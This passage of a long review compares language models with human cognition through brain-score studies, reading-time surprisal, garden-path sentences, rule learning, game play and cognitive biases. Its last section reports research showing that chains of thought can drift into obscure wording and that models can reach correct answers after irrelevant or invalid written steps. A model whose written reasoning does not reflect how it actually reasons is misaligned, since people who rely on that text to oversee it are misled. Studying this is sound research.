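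Brain scores and language skills can also fail to rise and fall together. When Oota and colleagues deleted half of the weights in the main layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its brain score fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. They also compressed models by storing their parameters less precisely, which sometimes weakened a model's handling of grammar, word forms or links between sentences without a matching fall in its brain score, although one compression method tended to lower both. The smallest models kept most of their language skills but had clearly lower brain scores.

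Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, removed the match between models' activations and brain scans, then measured which abilities declined. They used three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, and scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories. The training changed each model's activations so that they no longer predicted the scans, while keeping the model good at predicting text. A control model went through the same training with the scans in shuffled order, so it had no real match to unlearn.

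The researchers then ran more than 200 tests of whether a simple classifier could identify linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the models' activations. Overall, the models that had lost their match to the brain did significantly worse than the controls. The drop in performance seemed greatest for grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant difference when the researchers averaged the results across models and datasets. The effect also varied between models, and was inconsistent for GPT-2 on the spoken stories, where the training had removed less of the match. In another experiment, models trained to match the brain more closely did better than the controls, but not always better than the original models.

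This experiment changed the model, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation that the match matters for the model. But the training removed information and the tests measured what information was left, so neither reveals much about the steps the model uses. For example, activity in the brain's language regions may differ between nouns and verbs. If so, activations that can't predict the scans will have lost some of that distinction, and a classifier trained to identify nouns will do worse. But any system that understands English needs to tell nouns from verbs, whatever steps it uses.

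### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Most brain studies use ordinary stories, in which sentences with different meanings also have different words, so a model could match the brain by tracking the words alone. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences to separate meaning from word choice. One was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and others used mostly the same words in different roles. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner.

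The researchers calculated how similar the brain's activity was for each pair of sentences, then how similar a model's activations were for the same pair, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Unlike an encoding model, this method has no weights to fit, so a large model can't score higher just because it has more predictors.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every type of model they tested correlated positively with the brain, because most pairs differ in their words. The harder test used only the 918 pairs with many words in common:

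| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with the brain's language network |
|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Activations of language models (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of how its concepts relate | 0.047 |
| Words sorted by role, such as who acts and who receives | 0.070 |

The language models treated sentences with swapped roles as more similar than the brain did. But Fodor and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the models lack information about roles. They used GPT-4 to label the roles for the most successful method in the table. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its ratings of the harder pairs correlated with people's at 0.84, the highest of any method. The models can therefore work out who did what to whom, but they don't organize their summary of a sentence around those roles as much as the brain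 seems to.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the correlations are small and people's ratings of the harder pairs had almost no correlation with the brain data. If people's judgements of meaning don't predict these recordings, a model's failure to predict them is weak evidence that it understands sentences differently. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed, since the raters compared pairs of sentences while people in the scanner read one at a time. A reviewer whose comments appear with *When word order matters* notes that one language model did best across all the sentences. The reviewer also notes that the correlations for the role-based and graph-based methods were clearest in the visual cortex, so the appearance of the sentences may explain part of the result. But the methods ranked the same when the researchers controlled for activity in the visual cortex.

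### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activity, so it tests only whether the network represents what the brain does. If a brain region responds only to shape and a network represents both shape and texture, the network can predict the region's activity perfectly even though the region doesn't represent texture. Predicting the network's activity from the region's would reveal this difference.

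Researchers at York University in Canada did this with vision networks, which recognize objects in images, rather than language models. According to *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), an early version of the study, the best networks explained about half of the variation in neural activity in part of the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. But the monkeys' neural activity could not predict the activity of many units in those networks. Recording too few neurons does not fully explain this, since one monkey's recordings predicted another's about equally well in both directions. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the March announcement of the published version, adds that the parts of the networks that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. The test would be just as useful for language models, which have many more activations that a regression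 can use.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Prince, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) found that language models accurately predict the visual responses of monkeys, which have no language. The study compared networks with the brain activity of four people and six macaques that looked at the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Earlier studies had found that language models can predict activity in the human visual cortex, and some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes how people see. The monkey results weaken that inference. A caption that mentions a dog and a monkey's response to the dog both depend on what is in the photograph, so a model can predict the response even though the monkey has no language. This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks come to represent the same world, but it doesn't require the monkey and the model to share any process.

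### Surprisal and the time people take to read

Reading times are cheaper to collect than brain scans, and they are simpler to compare with a model because the comparison uses one number per word: surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that word. This is also the penalty used in pretraining, although reading researchers usually measure it in bits, with base-2 logarithms. A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits.

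According to surprisal theory, a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. In one experiment, reading time rose by roughly 2 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal from GPT-2. Before language models, researchers estimated predictability by asking people to complete sentences such as "I purchased a ___". This works for likely words, but comparing two unlikely ones, such as "banana" and "cassowary", could require millions of participants.

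For several years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this reversed in studies published from about 2022. Beyond a certain point, the better a model predicts the next word, the worse its surprisal explains how long people take to read it. Oh and Linzen argue that this happens because current models predict words much better than readers can, which they attribute to two kinds of memory.

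The first explanation is long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain more of their training text than people do of what they read. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers never knew that or have forgotten it. Models underestimate how long people spend on proper names, and larger models do so more, which is consistent with this explanation. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that models explained reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training. Some extra training on biology and physics textbooks helps a model predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much makes its predictions worse.

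Models also have near-perfect short-term memory of the text in front of them. When a passage repeats, a model gives the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people read them only somewhat faster. Readers also lose track of sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", in which the rat ate the malt. The verb "ate" is much harder for people to process than for models. In several studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words made its surprisal fit reading times better.

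Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They propose measuring how long people take to read a fact and then asking them whether they already knew it. They also suggest training models on no more text than a person encounters, removing facts that most readers don't know, or using recurrent networks, which must compress all preceding text into a fixed-size summary.

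If they are right, the reversal shows that people and models predict under different conditions, but not that they predict by different methods. A person who had read 15 trillion words and remembered them all might expect "Tupelo" too. The reversal is also less of a problem for the reflection view than it seems, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting what writers write, while reading times come from readers. Someone writing about Elvis's birthplace knows where it was, so a network that perfectly reproduced the writer's thinking would expect "Tupelo" even when readers don't.

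### When readers go back

"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to expect one structure but has another. "The old" are the people and "man" is a verb meaning to crew a boat, but most readers first take "the old man" as a person and get stuck at the second "the". Models predict only mild difficulty with such sentences. Oh and Linzen suggest that this may also come from memory, because a model might keep track of several structures at once while a person settles on one.

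Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested that explanation in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026). One of their examples is "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", in which someone fed the girl lamb. In an earlier experiment, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

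Researchers can't directly set how many structures GPT-2 considers, so they used networks that build explicit grammatical structures as they process a sentence. They lowered the limit on how many structures a network could keep from 1,000 to one. Keeping fewer increased the predicted delay, but not nearly enough to match human readers. The prediction was still far too small when they removed every correct structure, forcing the network to misread the sentence. The number of structures a reader can keep in mind therefore doesn't explain the gap between predicted and human delays, at least in this kind of network.

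Eye movements show more precisely where the gap is. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences and clearer versions of them. They separated the times when a reader's eyes moved forward from a word and the times when they moved back. For each set of surprisal values, they estimated how surprisal related to reading on ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict how people would read the difficult ones. Many of the 409 sets came from the same models at different stages of training, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters.

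The table shows how much harder garden-path sentences are than their clearer versions. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", the key word is "was".

| Extra difficulty | Key word: people | Key word: closest model | Next word: people | Next word: closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in the rate of going back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
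| Time before moving past the word when the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted a delay close to the human one when people kept reading, but it didn't account for most of the rereading. Adjusting the conversion from bits to milliseconds wouldn't fix this. The highest estimate was 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the model it came from gave no word in the difficult sentences or their clearer versions more than 25 bits. That allows a delay of at most 310 milliseconds, well short of 584. Words with similar surprisal also had very different effects. After a word of 12 to 15 bits, readers who went back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences, but 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No formula based on surprisal alone can fit both. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted even smaller delays.

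Timkey and colleagues think that people reread because they have noticed that they misread the sentence's structure and are correcting it. If so, rereading is better evidence for a difference in method than the Elvis example, because knowing more wouldn't remove the need for a correction. The difference could also matter in practice. NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example of an AI system that tests instructions for putting up a shelf by simulating a user. The simulation may miss an ambiguity about whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud if the model easily processes wording that would confuse a person.

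Further training can nevertheless make language models better at predicting how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained existing models further on garden-path sentences so that their surprisal matched human reading times. The models then predicted the delays on new garden-path sentences. They also explained reading times on ordinary text better than before, and kept their general language abilities. The mismatch between existing models' surprisal and human reading times is therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. It also doesn't refute surprisal theory, since people's expectations may differ from the models' predictions.

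But this result doesn't show that surprise causes the delay in people. Training can raise a word's surprisal until it matches the delay, even if readers slowed down to correct a misreading. Surprisal is also only one number per word, so it can represent how long a reader is delayed but not which earlier words the reader goes back to. If a model also predicted where people's eyes return, that would be better evidence that it recovers from a misreading as they do.

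## People and models given the same reasoning and learning tasks

Researchers can also give people and models the same hidden rule to find or the same game to learn, and compare how they reach an answer. As with the colour puzzles, equal scores are weak evidence that the two use the same method. A person and a model who each solve six of ten problems may have only two solved problems in common. If they fail on the same four, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two solvers who failed at random would match only once in 210 times. Even then, those four problems might need more steps by any method. The evidence is stronger if the two also spend extra effort on the same problems, give the same wrong answers, or improve after the same examples, because different methods are less likely to match on several measures than on one.

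The test conditions also have to match for people and models. An earlier study had found that people did reasonably well on deliberately tricky puzzle statements. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* replicated this only when people could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When people had less chance to reread, they did worse than a range of language models, and OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes. It is debatable which version is fairer, because a model has direct access to every earlier word, while a person has that only when the text is in view.

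### Time and written steps

In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the effort people and reasoning models put into solving problems, as well as their scores. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the tokens the models wrote before answering, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

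Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the time people spent on problems correlated with the number of tokens the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. The higher figure is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and almost any method would need more steps for a grid puzzle than for a sum. The lower figure leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of the correlation could also come from problem length, because a longer problem takes a person longer to read and gives a model more to restate.

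Arithmetic allows a closer test. People took longer over sums that required carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not reliably when they were in words. Hu and Wang found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, but not in the smaller model from the same family. Across four such contrasts, the models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 tests. That count overstates the evidence because it includes each test at three reasoning-effort settings, which hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. For the same reason, Hu and Wang's main finding, that the match with people stays the same at every setting, is weak evidence of what would happen if a model did think for longer.

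In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the extra tokens may not help models solve the problems. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote, and in one condition removed the written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones, which take people longer. This is compatible with Hu and Wang's result, because they measured which sums took more tokens, not how many more. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on harder problems because they learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions.

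Hu and Wang cite an experiment that is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions had an average correlation with people of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated, which were trained by reinforcement learning. If the explanation were right, the imitating models should have reproduced the link between difficulty and length especially well. The similarity to people may therefore come from learning to solve the problems, as the convergence view predicts, although the imitating models may also have been worse at solving them.

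In replies to their critics, de Varda and colleagues argued that the match is at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. People and models do more work on the same problems, as efficient solvers would, but need not take the same steps. Another critic, Dujmović, used an analogy with birds and cars to argue that correlated behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism. The two sides disagree less on this point than their letters suggest.

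### Successful and failed attempts

A person and a model can agree about which problems are hard and still respond to difficulty differently. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) looked for such a difference by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

Pooling different problems would hide the extra time that successful attempts take. In an invented example, eight of ten people solve an easy puzzle and two of the ten solve a hard one. On the easy puzzle, successful attempts take 60 seconds and failed ones take 50. On the hard puzzle, successful attempts take 120 seconds and failed ones take 100. Successful attempts take 20% longer on each puzzle, but when the two puzzles are combined, they average 72 seconds and failed ones average 90, because most successes are on the easy puzzle and most failures are on the hard one.

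On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually", even after Wang allowed for their length.

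The results for intuitive reasoning were in the same direction. On a third task, which involved relations between items, successful attempts tended to be longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model had made only five to eight errors. The data also included only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison is partly between different models. Running one model many times on the same puzzle would be a better test.

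This difference could come from incentives as much as from how people and models reason. A person working on a puzzle has other uses for the time and may stop when progress seems unlikely. A model trained only to get the right answer has much less incentive to stop. The two could therefore search for a rule in the same way and differ only in when they stop.

### Learning a hidden rule

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared how people and models learn over the course of a task. They used a 2016 experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. The adjective's meaning was one of 112 rules, each with 25 sets. Some rules combined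 features, such as "blue or small", and others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same colour as another object". The models received the objects as text, together with the correct labels for all earlier sets.

By the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 99% correctly for the simpler rules, compared with 93% for people. For the rules that depended on other objects, it got 74%, against 79% for people. Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. Its labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, but the rules were often not the intended ones:

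| Hidden rule | GPT-4's final rule | Earlier labels that GPT-4's rule explains |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% |
| Same colour as another object | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that is not green | 39% |

GPT-4 tended to list combinations of features that had been right so far. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the others. People may also build up lists of cases, at least for the harder rules, but the 2016 experimenters found people's own descriptions too vague to analyse.

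Loo and colleagues compared a model's learning with people's, object by object. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, on the proportion of people who had called each object wudsy. On new lists of objects, the model accounted for 85% of the variation in human responses, more than the previous best, a program that weighs possible rules built from logical operators. The model's accuracy often dipped where people's did, typically at an object that contradicted the best rule so far. A copy of Gemma trained on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted for only 58% of the variation, so the first model's match with people involved more than learning the rules.

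The tuned model's resemblance to people had limits. It did as well on 20 rules left out of its training, most of which shared elements with rules it had seen. On two rules about the majority or minority colour, which used a new kind of element, it behaved almost exactly like the untuned model. It also failed to learn "same colour as another object", which people learned well. Training on human responses therefore seems to have taught it how people handle particular kinds of rule rather than how people learn in general.

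In the January 2026 Brown Daily Herald article *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Feiman said the study had changed his mind about whether neural networks could reason logically. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who was not involved in the study, cautioned that the similarity could come from imitation, because models learn from human language. Tuning models on human responses makes imitation even harder to rule out.

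### A model fitted to human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the same approach to many psychology experiments. They trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama, on the choices people made in a collection of experiments called Psych-101. They also tested it on response times, which it was not trained to predict.

Centaur learned something about when people hesitate as well as what they choose. People usually take longer when several responses are about equally likely. Entropy measures this uncertainty. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, while options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have about 0.47 bits. Binz and colleagues used the entropy of Centaur's predictions to predict nearly four million response times. The resulting statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with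 75% using the original Llama and 77% using psychologists' models.

Critics reply that a good fit doesn't show that Centaur uses human processes. Vankov and colleagues cite a test of digit span, in which people hear a list of digits and repeat it. Most people manage about seven digits, but Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake. A psychologist's model of memory would normally include a limit that explains why people forget. Centaur can predict the effects of such a limit in familiar experiments without having one, and the difference appears only in experiments that go beyond the familiar ones.

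The objection is strong against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but the model can still be useful. Psychologists can use a model that predicts people's choices well to see how much of the behaviour their own theories miss. They can't use it to determine whether the missing part comes from a process like Centaur's.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The game experiment in *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) required much longer learning, and the models were not trained on the participants' behaviour. It used recordings of 32 people who learned simple video games in an fMRI scanner. The games showed coloured squares on a grid, and players had to find out which were obstacles, tools or goals. Each person played nine levels of six games, with a minute for each level.

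Eight open reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families received the same information as text, along with general hints about how such games work. They wrote out their reasoning before each move and could reread it later. Botos and colleagues compared them with two reinforcement-learning agents. DDQN learns which moves lead to rewards, and EfficientZero also learns to predict what will happen next so it can plan. A third program, EMPA, works out each game's rules from a built-in set of possibilities.

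The first column of figures compares how many steps the players needed to win a level for the first time. A distance of zero would mean the distribution of step counts was identical to people's.

| Player | Distance from people's steps to a first win | Median steps for each later win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |
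| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's times to first win were the closest to people's, but these times exist only for levels that a player won. People won 75% of levels, while the models won between 11% and 65%. V4-Pro won no more than 55%, so its times may look human partly because they leave out levels that people won and it didn't.

The two reinforcement-learning agents needed far more practice because they began without any knowledge of games. Their results count against a simple version of the convergence view, in which the task alone would lead any learner to learn as people do. But they don't show that a model needs human text, because EMPA, whose designers built in its starting knowledge, came about as close to people as the reasoning models did. People, EMPA and the reasoning models all start with useful expectations about how a game might work.

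The models differed most from people after their first win. People took a more direct route the next time, but some models repeated the winning route exactly, even when they had already written down a shorter one. For example, a model might again go to a locked door before fetching the key. This tendency was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it may reflect limited ability more than a lasting difference in method.

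Botos and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict brain activity in 21 of the players. In visual areas, the best models' predictions correlated with the recordings at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the reinforcement-learning agents. These figures are low, but the researchers couldn't easily estimate how high a perfect model would score because every player's game was different. The trained models scored more than six times as high as untrained networks of the same design, and shuffling the order of the activations also reduced the match. Network size therefore can't explain the match, although it could in some of the language studies.

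The brain result, though, provides little evidence about how people or models learn. The researchers showed each model the states of a game that a person was playing and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. Removing the hints, or 90% of the earlier history, made little difference to how well the activations predicted brain activity. Botos and colleagues conclude that people and models match in how they represent the current state of the game, not in how they learn or plan. The model that best predicted brain activity was also not the one that learned most like people.

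### Gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion

Learning a game involves deciding what to try and working out what the result means. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated the two. Players pressed one of four buttons at a time, and each press showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the button that favoured red. Some buttons were unavailable in each round, and players didn't know how many rounds they would get.

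Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the right one. Each red from button A multiplies the odds that A is the right one by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and each green multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 ÷ 0.5). Three reds in a row raise A's probability to 66%, and one green after that lowers it to 28%, just above the initial 25%. A player can go wrong by misjudging the evidence or by pressing buttons that provide little of it.

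Guiomar and colleagues measured the first kind of mistake by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the evidence a player had gathered. They measured the second by comparing that result with the success of an agent trained to choose informative buttons. They tested a wide range of models and 46 people, who each played 100 games.

People were right about 61% of the time, as was the best model, GPT-5 mini. Longer written reasoning mostly helped the models draw better conclusions. The best reasoning models matched people at drawing conclusions, and some did better. Reasoning helped much less with choosing which button to press, where the best quarter of people remained well ahead. The format may explain part of that gap, because models could waste a turn by choosing an unavailable button, while the screen prevented people from doing so.

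Guiomar and colleagues also fitted the same simple decision model to people and LLMs. One parameter measured whether a player gave too much weight to early or late evidence, and another measured how closely the final choice followed the evidence. Most LLMs became more like people on both parameters when they reasoned for longer. They ended up closer to people than did the language models that Binz and colleagues had tuned on human choices.

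The reasoning models could produce this surprising result without copying people. Skilled people weigh the evidence fairly well, so any model that gets better at the task will become more like them for a while. The models that drew better conclusions than people had already passed that stage. Improvement at the task explains why models become more like people and then surpass them, which fits the convergence view better than the reflection view. The remaining difference in how models and people choose evidence is harder to explain this way, because better choices would have improved the models' scores too.

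### Mistakes that people and models share

People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds right, but the same argument about cats is obviously wrong. Early language models also reasoned better about familiar content.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) tested people and language models on the Wason selection task. In its usual form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, a person has to turn over A and 7, but many choose A and 4. The task is easier with a realistic rule, such as one about who may drink alcohol. People, GPT-3.5 and two Google models all did significantly better with realistic rules, although people found even those difficult.

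This likeness did not last. In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gave a modified Wason task to people and more recent models in three languages:

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
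| Claude | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 85% | 88% | 45% |
| People | 19% | 29% | 49% |

The original task is famous, so the models' training data probably included many explanations of it. A model may score high on a modified version because it reasons well, or only because it recognizes the problem. ChatGPT's low score in Russian suggests that its performance, at least, depended partly on the problem's wording. People did best in Russian, so the wording that lowered ChatGPT's score does not explain people's mistakes.

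Language models also make mistakes that people don't. GPT-4, for example, had trouble counting 29 letters but not 30. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues traced such errors to training on text prediction, which should make a model more accurate when the right answer is common in text, even if frequency is irrelevant to the task. These errors are better evidence that models reach human-level ability by another route than shared errors are that models reflect human cognition, because a model could have picked up a shared error from human writing.

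A perfect score can also hide a difficulty that a model shares with people. In the experiment with puzzle statements, Llama-2-70B, an older model, made no errors when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. But it was less confident when a statement described two people doing something to each other, and people also made more mistakes on those statements.

Reasoning models can avoid some biases, but this makes them more expensive to run. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether the way a choice is presented, such as making one option the default, sways models. The strongest models became about as resistant as people only when they reasoned at length. Even at a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 wrote roughly 200 to 500 tokens for each step of a decision, which made it nearly 30 times as expensive as at the minimal setting. A finding that people and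 models are similarly biased can therefore depend on how long the models were allowed to reason.

### Hundreds of experiments at once

Individual experiments can be misleading if researchers mostly publish striking similarities or differences. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments from 100 papers, mainly on everyday judgements such as what someone is thinking, who is to blame, or how objects will move. They converted each experiment to a standard format, which software used to produce both the version for people and the prompt for models. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

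For each experiment, they calculated the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. On text, the best model scored 0.59, while two halves of the human participants agreed with each other at 0.93, after a correction for the smaller groups. The best scores were 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video, against human figures of 0.95 and 0.92. The real gap may be larger, because a correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the answers. A model whose blame ratings were all 20 points higher than people's could still score 1.

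Errors in converting the experiments don't seem to explain why the models' answers differed from people's. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers scored 0.84 for similarity to the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Greater ability doesn't explain the difference either. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini averaged 73% and people 79%, and its answers were more like people's where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. That is a small sample, but being better at the tasks can't explain differences on the many questions that have no correct answer.

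On average, Gemini matched people worst on physical reasoning, but its scores varied widely within every topic, and sometimes within a single paper. It could name the paper behind 29 of the 175 experiments, which suggests that its training data included information about some of them. However, how well it matched the participants was not significantly related to whether it recognized the paper.

People also disagree with each other more than a model disagrees with itself. When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers hardly varied. So they asked the models to state how likely each answer was, and compared those estimates with the spread of human answers. The best models came fairly close on text. But this may test what a model knows about human disagreement more than how it reaches its own judgement, since a model could predict people's answers without thinking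 like them.

Larger open models matched people better on text, images and video. Once the researchers accounted for size, newer models were not significantly better on text or images. Models' resemblance to people has also risen much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because answers in mathematics and code can be checked automatically during training, while questions about blame have no answer to check. If they are right, more reinforcement learning on checkable answers could make models much better at mathematics without making their everyday judgements any more like people's.

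## What written chains of thought show about the process

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, reads like a person thinking aloud. The model tries an approach, writes "wait" or "aha", and starts again. But the model learned from worked solutions that people wrote, so it could produce similar text whatever its own method is. The text is good evidence of how the model reasons, and so of whether it reasons like a person, only if the answer depends on what the text means to a reader.

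Chains of thought resemble human thinking partly because of choices developers make. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and its chains of thought mixed English and Chinese. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to reduce this mixing in the final version, R1.

Training can also make the text less like ordinary English. Bronson Schoen of the safety organization Apollo Research, who reads unedited chains of thought, found that words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common as training went on. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports Schoen's estimate that these words are close to their English meaning about a third of the time and unclear otherwise. This makes the text harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model's method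 is unlike a person's, because people's private notes can drift into shorthand too.

### Correct answers after irrelevant steps

A real chain of thought can run to dozens of pages of ambiguous prose, which makes it hard to check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the square with the lowest score first. A square's score is the number of moves taken to reach it plus the fewest moves that could remain. For example, a square that takes 4 moves to reach and is 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal scores 4 + 5 = 9. The search record lists each square with both numbers, so a program can check every step.

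One network's training data contained 500,000 mazes and their correct paths. A second network's data also included a search record before each path. In a third network's data, the search record before each correct path came from a different maze. The table shows how often each network found a path through new mazes.

| Written steps in training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with more long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
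|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| From the right maze | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The network trained on mismatched records never wrote a valid search of the maze it was solving, but did about as well as the one trained on correct records. In a smaller experiment, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of mismatched records grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the steps' consistency matters more than their correctness.

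Networks trained on correct records also sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. On the hardest mazes in one test, only 52% of correct paths came after a valid search. A single mistake makes the whole record invalid, so some of the other searches may have been mostly right. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably strengthen the link between valid searches and correct paths. For a network trained on another type of maze, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of correct paths that came after a valid search from 81% to 43%.

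The length of the text was an equally unreliable guide. The rank correlation between the length of A*'s search and the length of the network's text was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on an unfamiliar type. A link between difficulty and length, like the one in the cost-of-thinking study, can therefore depend on what a network saw in training.

Irrelevant steps can help because a network runs all its layers for every token, and later tokens can draw on the results. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that even strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. A dot lets the network do extra computation, but unlike a written number, it can't carry a result back to the first layer for further work.

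The maze experiment shows that a network can learn to benefit from meaningless steps, but it doesn't show that LLMs normally use their steps this way. The small networks had never read human text, and the steps came from an algorithm, not a person. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, an existing LLM, on the same three kinds of example and got largely consistent results. But that training taught the model to write steps that didn't fit the problem, which isn't a goal of ordinary training.

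Deleting steps from ordinary chains of thought tests this more directly. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered accuracy. People also write steps they don't need, so this result doesn't show that the models differ from people. Someone who adds up a bill twice, for example, would usually get the same answer without the second addition. A fair comparison would require measuring people's written working in the same way.

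### The approximate-retrieval hypothesis

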